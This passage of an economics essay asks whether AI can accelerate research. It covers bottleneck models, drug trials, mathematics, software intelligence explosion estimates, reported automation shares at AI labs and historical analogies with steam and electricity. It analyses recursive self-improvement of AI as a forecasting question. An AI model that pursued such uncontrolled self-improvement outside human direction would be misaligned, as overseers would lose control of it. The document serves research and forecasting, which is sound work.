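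The limit in science is much harder to locate. Biologists struggled for decades to predict the shapes of proteins, until the AI system AlphaFold predicted many of them well. The information had been in the data, but people hadn't been able to extract it, and an observer might reasonably have blamed their errors on the complexity of nature instead. Human performance is therefore weak evidence of how far reasoning can go, at least in fields with many good measurements.

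Smith thinks AI could raise productivity greatly even if it never becomes much cleverer than people. Companies can run more copies of it, and it may find patterns too complex for a person to grasp. It can also absorb craft knowledge that nobody has written down. His example is the German firm Zeiss, which makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. No single employee knows how the company does it. Sensors and cameras on a factory floor might record thousands of small, unwritten tricks, and an AI system could suggest more to try. This partly answers Reed, because it would collect data that don't yet exist. But the factory has to be running to produce those data, and every suggested improvement has to be tested on real glass.

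### Bottlenecks inside the laboratory

Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the 2019 model of automation and growth, has worked out what these limits do to the pace of research. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats a research project as a list of tasks, some for people and some for machines, and combines them with the same formula that the last section applied to the whole economy. In his main example σ is 0.5. (He writes it as a "bottleneck" parameter of −1.)

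About a third of R&D spending goes on things other than labour. If all of these inputs became infinitely productive and people kept doing their present tasks, research would speed up by a factor of 2.25. Progress would be 1.5 times as fast with the same staff, and laboratories could spend the money they saved on hiring 50 per cent more people, which would multiply progress by another 1.5. But much of that third is spent on buildings, materials and instruments that AI cannot replace. If AI accounts for half of the non-labour tasks, infinitely capable AI would speed up research by a factor of only 1.44.

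The result changes completely when AI also takes over tasks from the researchers. In the next table, the column for σ = 0.5 follows Benjamin Jones's example, and the others apply his formula to a lower and a higher σ. Each entry is an upper limit because it assumes that all the machines are infinitely good at their tasks.

| Share of researchers' tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0.3 | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0.5 | Maximum speed-up, σ = 0.67 |
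|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 times | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
| 25% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 50% | 4.8 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 75% | 13 times | 36 times | 216 times |
| 90% | 48 times | 225 times | 3,375 times |

At a σ of 0.5, research cannot become ten times as fast until AI does slightly more than half of researchers' current tasks. Beyond that point, the more tasks AI takes over, the less productive it has to be at them. If people kept 40 per cent of their tasks, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive to reach that speed, compared with ten times if people kept 20 per cent.

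The evidence for the value of 0.5 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones. They found bottlenecks in all of the hundreds of scientific and technical fields they studied, with a σ of about 0.5 in the median field. They estimated σ from differences between the people on research teams, so the study doesn't show how machines combine with people. Jones adds an example from his own work. Inverting one large matrix by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, but economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced millions of times faster.

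This is good evidence against expecting much from superhuman skill at a few tasks. It is weaker evidence about AI systems that read, write code, plan experiments and interpret results, because these systems take on more tasks, which moves them down the rows of the table, as well as getting better at the tasks they already do. The model also covers only the immediate effect of better AI. Benjamin Jones notes that later gains will probably be smaller if ideas keep getting harder to find. Unless most fields speed up, the slow ones will limit how much the fast ones add to the economy.

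### How many researchers can work at once

Even in a field where AI could do every task, more researchers might not mean proportionally faster progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an analysis for Epoch AI, starts by observing that a second identical factory doubles the output of goods, while a second research team doing identical work only produces another copy of the same blueprint, which adds nothing.

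The usual idea production function allows for some duplicated effort through λ, but it sets no upper limit on the progress that more effort can produce. With λ at 0.5, a million times the effort always yields a thousand times the progress. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test each improvement, and doubling productivity would probably take several such rounds. Extra engineers can try more things in each round, but they can't start the next round before the current one ends.

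He therefore adds another input, "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets researchers divide up work and put it back together. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means to use them all at once. Examples would include an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes together, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In this model, automated research can still cause an explosion in technology if such tools improve as fast as the number of researchers grows. If they improve more slowly, the explosion is slower too, and if they lag far enough behind, growth may rise to a higher rate and stay there.

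AI systems that do research have some advantages over human researchers. New copies start with the same knowledge, need no training and can read each other's notes at once. Trammell expects a large one-off gain from this. But copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

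Both effects occurred together in one small experiment. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes automated laboratories, run by AI agents, that share their findings through a common archive. Three laboratories working in parallel reached given levels of accuracy sooner than one alone, but they cost about three times as much ($280 rather than $92), and some of the extra work was redundant. The experiment covered only one small computing problem, so its results can't establish how a million laboratories would perform on a large one.

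Human scientists who use AI may be converging in a similar way. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, cite a study by Hao and colleagues of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics narrowed by almost 5 per cent. Productive scientists may have adopted AI first, so the threefold difference is surely not all due to the tools. AI can also widen the range of research. After AlphaFold 2 appeared, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on other proteins.

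Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them. If so, we can learn little from the past about the limits of coordination, because research has never had workers to spare. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and the same amount of time, to see when adding agents stops helping. Until someone does this at scale, forecasts that multiply the number of AI researchers by thousands will depend on a value of λ that no one has observed in that range.

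### Speed and yield in drug development

A hypothetical drug industry shows how these limits combine. Suppose each drug takes 4 years to discover and another 8 to test and get approved. Each year 100 candidates enter testing, and 10 of them eventually succeed. If AI cut discovery time to zero, drugs would reach patients in 8 years instead of 12, so the process would be only 1.5 times faster.

Nor does a faster pipeline mean more drugs. If hospitals and budgets can still handle only 100 new candidates a year, 10 will succeed as before, though each will draw on science that is four years fresher. The number of approvals rises if AI picks better candidates. Suppose the success rate doubles from 10 to 20 per cent:

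| Illustrative case | Years from idea to approval | Approvals per year from 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 12 | 10 |
| Instant discovery | 8 | 10 |
| Success rate doubles | 12 | 20 |
| Both | 8 | 20 |

Thinking faster cannot shorten an eight-year test by much, and people who predict modest effects are right about that. But they tend to focus on speed, and better reasoning might also raise the yield of each trial. Doubling that yield would add as much as doubling the number of hospitals and patients available for trials. This is how Amodei can accept that experiments are slow and still expect rapid progress in medicine.

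Higher yield can also increase speed, because trials of more effective drugs need fewer patients. The number needed falls with the square of the drug's effect. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 250 patients in each group to detect an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much patients differ), but only about 63 to detect one twice as large. Amodei similarly attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work. Safety checks and long-term outcomes limit this gain, however. A trial must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, and a trial that tests whether patients live five years longer must run for at least five years.

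Whether AI can double the yield depends on why candidates fail. A molecule may do what it was designed to do and still not help patients, because its designers misunderstood the disease. Better reasoning about existing data could prevent some of these failures, but preventing others will require more data from patients. The studies that Bazzichi and colleagues review suggest that both kinds of failure occur. AI speeds up drug discovery most for drugs of medium novelty and in firms whose experts can weed out false leads. For very new drugs, AI systems presumably have less data to learn from.

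Few AI-designed drugs have clinical results yet. Jayatunga and colleagues tallied the early results in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). Between 80 and 90 per cent of the molecules passed phase I, which mainly tests safety, well above the industry's usual rate. About 40 per cent passed phase II, which tests whether a drug works, roughly the usual rate. The sample was tiny, especially in phase II, but if the pattern holds, AI has so far improved the chemistry more than the understanding of disease. A better phase I rate also sends more candidates into later, more expensive trials, so it doesn't produce the doubling in the table unless companies expand those trials too.

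Insilico Medicine's lung drug rentosertib has had a more encouraging result. AI helped to choose both the biological target and the molecule. In a trial that *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, 71 patients with a scarring disease of the lungs took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial mainly tested safety, so a larger trial would have to confirm the benefit. The result is evidence that AI can find a promising drug, but it gives little indication yet of how often AI will do so.

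### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

In mathematics, turning an idea into a finished result takes almost nothing except reasoning and checking, while medicine also requires recruiting patients. If the accounts of bottlenecks are right, AI should have advanced much further in mathematics than in medicine, and it has. Smith reports that an AI model recently disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for 87 years, and that the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. He also says the best models can now solve, almost easily, problems left by the prolific Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

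At that rate, checking could become the slow part even in mathematics. Suppose an AI model produced 700 manuscripts at once, each claiming a new theorem. If a specialist needed a week to check each one, checking them all would take one person more than 13 years, and far fewer than 700 of the theorems might turn out to be correct and interesting.

Most of the burden of checking a model's proofs would disappear if the model also wrote them in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Someone would still have to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the manuscript's claim and decide whether the result is worth knowing. These tasks take little work compared with a clinical trial, and AI may take over part of them.

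Reasoning seems to have been the scarce input in mathematics more than in medicine. The Jacobian conjecture went unresolved for 87 years even though the tools needed to attack it cost almost nothing, so mathematicians had lacked the right idea. Drug companies already have more candidates than they can afford to test. More machine reasoning helps them choose among these, and it helps most at steps where good data already exist, such as predicting a protein's structure. AlphaFold made that step vastly faster, but Benjamin Jones points out that the overall speed of drug development changed little.

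Mathematical results also reach the economy slowly, if at all, so even hundreds of new theorems would be a poor guide to future GDP. Software makes up much more of the economy and is almost as easy to test. Oettl (2026) explains in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* that AI can write a program, test it and revise it thousands of times without touching the physical world, whereas new drugs and new chips need physical tests. Research on AI falls between these cases because its experiments are digital but need many chips.

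## AI research on a fixed stock of chips

AI research is the field where reasoning is most likely to drive progress with little help from other inputs. Its only large physical input is compute, the computing power that companies use to train, test and run AI models, and its experiments don't involve patients or cell cultures. If millions of machine researchers couldn't speed up this field, they would probably achieve even less in fields that also need laboratories and factories.

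### The loop and the condition for it to accelerate

AI systems can find better algorithms, which get the same performance from less compute. A company can then run more AI researchers on the same chips, or train more capable ones, and these find still better algorithms. If this loop improves AI rapidly while the stock of chips stays nearly fixed, the result is a software-only intelligence explosion. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines what would happen once AI could do every task in AI research. It estimates that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, so the number of AI researchers running on a fixed set of chips could also double every six months, even before efficiency gains accelerate.

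But good ideas get harder to find, so the loop accelerates only if the growing research effort more than makes up for that. Whether it does depends on the return to research effort, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the idea production function, this return equals λ/(1 − φ). If it is above one, each doubling of cumulative effort adds enough researchers to complete the next doubling in less time.

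Suppose AI does all the research, λ is one, and efficiency first doubles in six months. With a return of 2, the second doubling takes about four months and the third takes three. With a return of 0.5, the second takes a year and the third takes two years. The historical return for the US economy is about a third, far too low for acceleration, but the figures for computer chips imply a return of about five.

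Estimates for software lie close to the threshold of one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, and most of their ranges include one. Besiroglu told Patel that such estimates leave unclear whether software progress would accelerate or merely stay exponential. The estimates may also credit researchers' ideas with some progress that depended on compute. Forethought measures research effort by the number of people in the field, but the compute available to them grew enormously over the same years.

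We also can't tell from a return above one how far or how fast the loop would go. In the example with a return of 2, efficiency becomes infinite after about 20 months, which suggests the equation no longer describes reality by then. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this result depends on the particular equation economists use. With slightly different equations, efficiency grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite.

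Ord also considers how long each round of the loop takes. If a new generation of AI takes at least three months to design, train and put to work, at most four generations fit in a year. With a 1.5-fold improvement each time, efficiency rises fivefold in a year, and with a tenfold improvement, 10,000-fold. Both are fast, but growth cannot become infinite unless the time per generation shrinks towards zero. Forethought accepts that training runs could slow the loop, but suggests that better algorithms would also shorten those runs.

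### The compute objection

Researchers usually have to test an algorithm to know whether it works, and testing takes chips. Extra researchers can choose experiments more carefully, but eventually they will be using their chips as well as possible. Progress then slows, because later ideas need more experiments than earlier ones did.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) restates this objection with the weak-link formula, giving compute (K) and research labour (L) equal weights:

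Pace of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Set both inputs, and the pace, to 1 today. If L becomes unlimited while K stays at 1 and ρ is negative, the pace approaches

Maximum pace = (½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ)

With ρ at −0.2, the maximum speedup is 2^5, or 32, so even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could make progress only about 30 times as fast as today. The table gives the maximum for other values of ρ, and the pace of progress with finite increases in research labour.

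| ρ | Equivalent σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 13 | 34 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

Small differences in ρ have little effect at first but a very large effect later. Researchers at Epoch AI, who raised the objection, cited Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for σ in American manufacturing. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of less than six times today's pace. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3 for the economy as a whole, which would lower the ceiling to 1.35 times today's pace.

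Forethought defines an intelligence explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) in under a year and without new hardware. By a common estimate, algorithms now become about three times as efficient each year. At that pace, a 100,000-fold rise would take ten and a half years, so an intelligence explosion would require progress to average more than ten times today's pace. A ceiling of six rules that out even if ideas don't get harder to find, while a ceiling of 32 leaves some room for it.

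### Reasons to think the bottleneck is weaker

Forethought argues that estimates from manufacturing are a poor guide to AI research. In the underlying studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by only about a factor of two, so, as discussed earlier, the estimates may not hold for enormous changes. The studies also tend to cover short periods. Over longer periods, firms find production methods that suit whatever has become abundant, and the long-run history of growth fits a ρ of zero quite well. A factory may need decades to reorganise, but fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

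The manufacturing studies also count workers without allowing for workers who become cleverer or think faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median respondent guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company instead of the typical one. Eight guesses are weak evidence for that figure, but quality does seem to matter, because a better researcher can get more from the same chips by choosing a more informative experiment or stopping a hopeless one early.

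Forethought also thinks there are many ways to improve AI and only one has to work. If large experiments become a bottleneck, researchers can try smaller ones, collect better data or build better software around an existing model. This would reverse the weak-link formula, since progress would depend on the most promising route even if the others failed. The argument works only if at least one route needs little extra compute and can improve AI a great deal.

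Forethought concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0 and gives an intelligence explosion a 10 to 40 per cent chance. These estimates rest largely on its judgement that a maximum speed-up below 10 times is implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. That judgement draws on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. Forethought acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum. Its claim that compute would not matter much in the early stages also seems slightly too strong, since a thousandfold increase in research labour makes progress 10 times as fast at a ρ of −0.2, compared with 32 times at a ρ of zero.

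### Two estimates from the same data

Only one study, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), has tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, compared the price of compute with researchers' wages, and examined how the companies' mix of compute and researchers changed as compute became cheaper.

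Their first version is based on the amount of compute. When wages rose by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, the companies used about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee, so compute's share of spending rose as its price fell. This response gives an estimate of 2.58 for σ, which is well above one, so compute would not be a bottleneck.

In the second version, research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. These models grew faster than compute became cheaper, so each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as if they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve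 nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions give opposite answers because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. The contrast mostly holds in other checks. Whitfill and Wu used local wage levels to reduce the risk that some other change was driving both prices and choices, and obtained estimates of 2.77 and 0.13.

One check, which calculates the price of compute differently, lowers the first estimate from above one to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar, but an estimate below one implies a ceiling. With equal weights, that ceiling is about 300 times today's pace, and the statistical margin of error runs from about five times today's pace to no ceiling.

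The data are also weak. There are only 27 yearly observations, many of the wages come from job advertisements and similar sources, and nobody outside the companies knows how much compute went to research each year. Whitfill and Wu assume that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a serious problem for the second version because it fixes the number of large experiments. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the error would do no harm, but if the true ratio changed over time, it could distort both results.

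The main disagreement is whether researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models. Forethought doubts that they do. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms kept improving. And if researchers can learn from experiments of a fixed size, each gain in efficiency lets them run more experiments on the same chips, so neither input to research is fixed.

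Hans Gundlach and colleagues found evidence on the other side by retraining older models with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that they account for a roughly 6,900-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, and that all but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefits depend on scale. Small experiments could easily have missed such benefits. But researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they knew more compute was coming. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have had reason to look for other methods.

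### What history and researchers' guesses can add

In his conversation with Patel, Besiroglu argued from history that chips are a bottleneck. Traditional software has improved at roughly the same rate as hardware, about 30 per cent a year, and AI algorithms began to improve faster around the time companies began to use much more compute. Important innovations tend to come from laboratories with many chips, and several of these innovations, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models), made better use of chips.

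Patel was not convinced that the compute had caused the progress, and pointed out that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far less of it. Erdil replied that this is what one would expect if compute and research are complements, because a badly run laboratory can lack good research even when it has plenty of chips. His answer is fair, but it also means that we can't conclude from the success of companies with many chips that compute was the scarcer input.

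Patel then cited a survey by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had asked AI researchers how much their progress would slow if they had one thirtieth of the compute. In Patel's account they said they would make about a third of their usual progress. (He went on to describe the result as a tenth of the compute and a loss of one third, so the figures are uncertain.)

Taken at face value, the first version of the answer is strong evidence against a tight bottleneck. Suppose that doubling both compute and researchers doubles the pace of progress, and that a laboratory with a thirtieth of its compute keeps a third of its pace. Then 30 times as many researchers on today's compute would speed up progress tenfold. The formula with a ρ of −0.2 gives a speedup of only about four times.

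Erdil objected that an individual researcher with fewer chips still benefits from discoveries by others who have plenty. Nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has a thirtieth of the compute. Besiroglu added that some companies give their teams different amounts of compute and staff, but they haven't published the results. Even those results might not be very informative, since companies avoid the extreme imbalances that would be most useful to study.

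Despite this uncertainty, Besiroglu said "quite high" when asked how likely the software loop would be if human-level AI arrived in 2027. Such an early arrival would imply that software had improved a great deal without much extra compute.

### How strong the loop is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) models how strong the loop is at present, without settling which formula is right. It traces the effect of an improvement in algorithms once round the loop by multiplying three quantities: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much research effort increases with more capable AI, and how much more capable AI becomes with better algorithms. If the product is greater than one, progress accelerates without any growth in human labour or compute.

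They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests. They set the first quantity to one because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at about 4.5 index points per doubling of efficiency. With these values, the loop sustains itself if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

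Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in productivity is about 9 per cent for each point a model's score rises. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency increases research effort by only about 50 per cent, rather than the 100 per cent required.

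The fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, and even a twofold gain over the 16 points would be only 4 per cent a point. But an average over 16 points also hides any recent rise in the gain per point. If productivity had reached 1.4 times its starting level after the first eight points and four times its starting level after all 16, each of the last eight points would have added 14 per cent, which is almost enough.

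The threshold is also uncertain. Estimates of how fast algorithms improve, taking all methods together, range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year. If algorithms improved tenfold a year while research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be about two and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9 per cent. The calculation is therefore stronger evidence that the loop is close to the threshold than that it falls short of it.

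A loop that passed the threshold might also fall back below it. AI may speed up some parts of model development more than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". For example, if a piece of code already uses chips at 50 per cent of their potential, more reasoning can at most double its speed. Once such gains ran out, progress would slow until AI began to improve the parts it had left to people.

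### More tasks and more workers

Tadepalli's October 2026 paper separates two kinds of progress in the same loop. AI becomes more capable when it can do a larger share of research tasks, and more efficient when it does more work per chip on tasks it can already do. In the usual model, enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. This implies, implausibly in Tadepalli's view, that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models.

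In his model, a software explosion requires progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do become the bottleneck, as in Baumol's cost disease. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the AI workforce never grows. Each kind of progress has its own return to research effort, and both returns must be above one.

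To estimate the return on capability, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI completes with a 50 per cent success rate. He combines them with data on how long the test tasks take people and estimates that each doubling of this length automates about 60 per cent of the remaining work. The resulting return on capability is 3.45, well above one. The return on efficiency is only 1.07, because AI efficiency and the number of researchers have grown at almost the same rate.

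When Tadepalli varied the inputs over the range of published evidence, both returns exceeded one in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The rate at which efficiency improves accounts for almost half of the uncertainty. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. A different value for this rate could also reverse the result of Cunningham and colleagues, so better measurements of it would be more useful than another model.

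The 49 per cent figure also leaves out the compute objection. The model uses compute only to run AI researchers, not their experiments, so a shortage of chips for experiments would make an explosion less likely than the simulations suggest. Two other omissions lower the figure. The model never lets AI take over the last human tasks, and it treats superhuman judgement about which research to pursue as only a gain in efficiency.

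### What the laboratories report

AI companies have the best data on how much AI contributes to their research, but they publish little of it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. According to Tadepalli, the company divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and used its own models to rate how far AI had automated each one. It did not publish the individual results. Claude does this work under human supervision, so the 26 per cent figure does not mean that it has replaced the people working on those tasks.

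Even full automation of that share would have a limited effect. Tadepalli's formula gives the maximum research effort, relative to people working alone, when AI has unlimited capacity on a share α of the tasks and the staff move to the rest:

Maximum research effort = (1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

With α at 26 per cent and his σ of 0.61, the maximum is about 2.2 times. With α at 75 per cent, it would be 35 times. The rise in α from 1 to 26 per cent in six months has therefore probably had less effect so far than its size suggests, but a few more rises of that size would matter far more.

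In the same month, OpenAI announced in the post *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. The news site Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. An automated intern adds research labour, but people still choose which experiments get scarce chips.

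Other figures measure activity more than progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They also quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The second figure shows that OpenAI considers this work worth using chips that could have run experiments. Neither figure measures how much faster algorithms improved as a result, and both companies benefit if customers and investors believe the effect is large.

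Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish how they divide their spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. They also suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be a direct but expensive test for a bottleneck. A cheaper method is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

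### Why a successful loop might not speed up the economy

The loop depends on AI getting better at improving AI, which takes a narrower range of skills than most of the economy does. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into the loop, and they are likely to include skill at other tasks whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as programming and much of mathematics. Progress on these tasks could accelerate for years while AI improved slowly at work whose results are hard to judge or for which little data exists.

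Progress in narrow capabilities might lead to broader progress. A system optimizing only its test scores could discover a way for AI to learn new jobs from a few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere. A company with better models can also attract more money and buy more chips, if manufacturers can supply them, which would ease the compute bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues consider both possibilities but expect narrow capabilities to accelerate first.

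Even broad success in AI research would give the economy only more and better reasoning. A software explosion could bring the 19 to 50 per cent gain calculated earlier for free cognitive labour within a few years instead of decades. Cleverer AI would not by itself increase that gain, because the calculation already assumed unlimited cognitive work. A larger gain would require changes to the non-cognitive tasks in the industries that use AI.

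## Complementary changes in other industries

Besiroglu compares an "intelligence explosion" to a "horsepower explosion" to illustrate how much other industries have to change before a new technology brings benefits. He told Patel that physical power grew drastically during the Industrial Revolution, but that farming, transport, law and finance also changed, and people moved from the countryside into cities. Besiroglu thinks these changes may have mattered as much as the added power, and he expects AI to be one part of a similar mixture of changes. Historical estimates of how much steam added to British growth offer a way to check the comparison.

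### Steam in the Industrial Revolution

Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam contributed to growth in British labour productivity. He counted the extra steam equipment available to each worker, weighted by the income it earned, and the savings from better engines. For example, a horsepower of steam cost a textile mill about £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4 in 1910, at 1900 prices. Across the 9.7 million horsepower in use, the saving came to 1.8 per cent of GDP, or 0.05 percentage points of growth a year over 40 years. Crafts made similar estimates for railways and steamships, added them up, and compared the total with an existing estimate for computers, software and telecommunications equipment in the United States.

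| Technology and period | Contribution to labour productivity growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam, Britain, 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam, Britain, 1830–50 | 0.20 |
| Steam, Britain, 1850–70 | 0.41 |
| Steam, Britain, 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Computing and communications, US, 1974–90 | 0.68 |
| Computing and communications, US, 1991–95 | 0.87 |
| Computing and communications, US, 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

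Britain's steam capacity rose 33-fold between 1760 and 1830, from 5,000 to 165,000 horsepower. Yet in 1830 steam engines made up only about 1.5 per cent of the capital stock and supplied no more power than water wheels. Crafts's growth figures imply that labour productivity rose by about 0.4 per cent a year between 1780 and 1831, and steam accounts for at most about a twentieth of that. Steam's contribution peaked between 1850 and 1870, roughly a century after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and even then it accounted for only about a third of productivity growth.

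These figures support Besiroglu, but part of the delay came from the engines themselves. A horsepower of steam cost a Manchester mill as much in 1830 as in 1800. High-pressure engines used much less coal but needed better boilers, which became economic for textile mills only in the 1840s. Engineers put most of their effort into high pressure after 1850, when progress in the theory of heat explained why it worked. Steamships on long routes carried so much coal that they had little room for cargo. Voyages from Britain to the Far East became viable only when engines burned less coal and the steel industry supplied cheap steel for lighter hulls.

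AI is improving much faster than steam engines did, so this part of the delay may be short. Crafts notes that the age of steam had no equivalent of Moore's Law, the rapid and regular improvement of computer chips. He estimates that steam took about 80 years to have a major effect on productivity and electricity about 40, while computers did so quite quickly. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, but they give little reason to assume that AI will take as long as steam.

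The method also doesn't count benefits that steam brought to firms that never paid for them, such as the advantages of clustering factories together. Crafts argues that these benefits were negligible before 1850 and perhaps important later, which would strengthen his conclusion about timing. The method doesn't show how fast Britain would have grown without steam either, since people would have invested the money in something else. The comparison with computers is slightly unfair because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. Crafts estimates that this adds a little under 0.2 percentage points to the figures for computing, too little to change the ranking.

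### Why makers and users wait for each other

Steam, electricity and computers are the standard examples of general-purpose technologies, which most industries use and which prompt further inventions in each. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, quote the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who wrote in 1995 that most such technologies open up opportunities rather than offering complete solutions. When the technology improves, research in the industries that use it becomes more productive. Those industries' inventions give the technology's makers a larger market and a reason to improve it again.

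This exchange can speed up progress once it is under way, but it can be slow to start. Suppose a manufacturer could develop a better electric motor for $60 million, and a factory owner could develop a layout to suit it for another $60 million. Neither is worth anything alone, but together they are worth $200 million, which the two firms would split equally. If both invest, each gains $40 million, but a firm that invests alone loses $60 million. Each firm therefore has a reason to wait for the other to invest first.

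The problem gets worse when there are many users. A factory owner who buys motors early helps pay for better ones, and every later buyer benefits without sharing that cost. Reasoning alone doesn't solve this, because each firm may know what to do and still have no assurance that the other will do its part. They need a contract, a large customer willing to go first, or one company that develops both the technology and its uses.

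### How factories adopted electricity

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. As Devine (1983) recounts in *From Shafts to Wires*, the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory. American manufacturers replaced this system in four steps.

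1. **A new engine on the old system.** From 1883, some factories used an electric motor to turn the shafts and left everything else in place. One motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms. Electricity suited small workshops and mills far from their source of power, but in most large factories steam was still cheaper.
2. **Group drive.** From the 1890s, manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. They could now stop one group without stopping the rest, but they still needed belts.
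3. **Unit drive.** Each machine got its own motor, so the factory no longer needed shafts. Group drive stayed popular until the 1920s, when many firms made this change.
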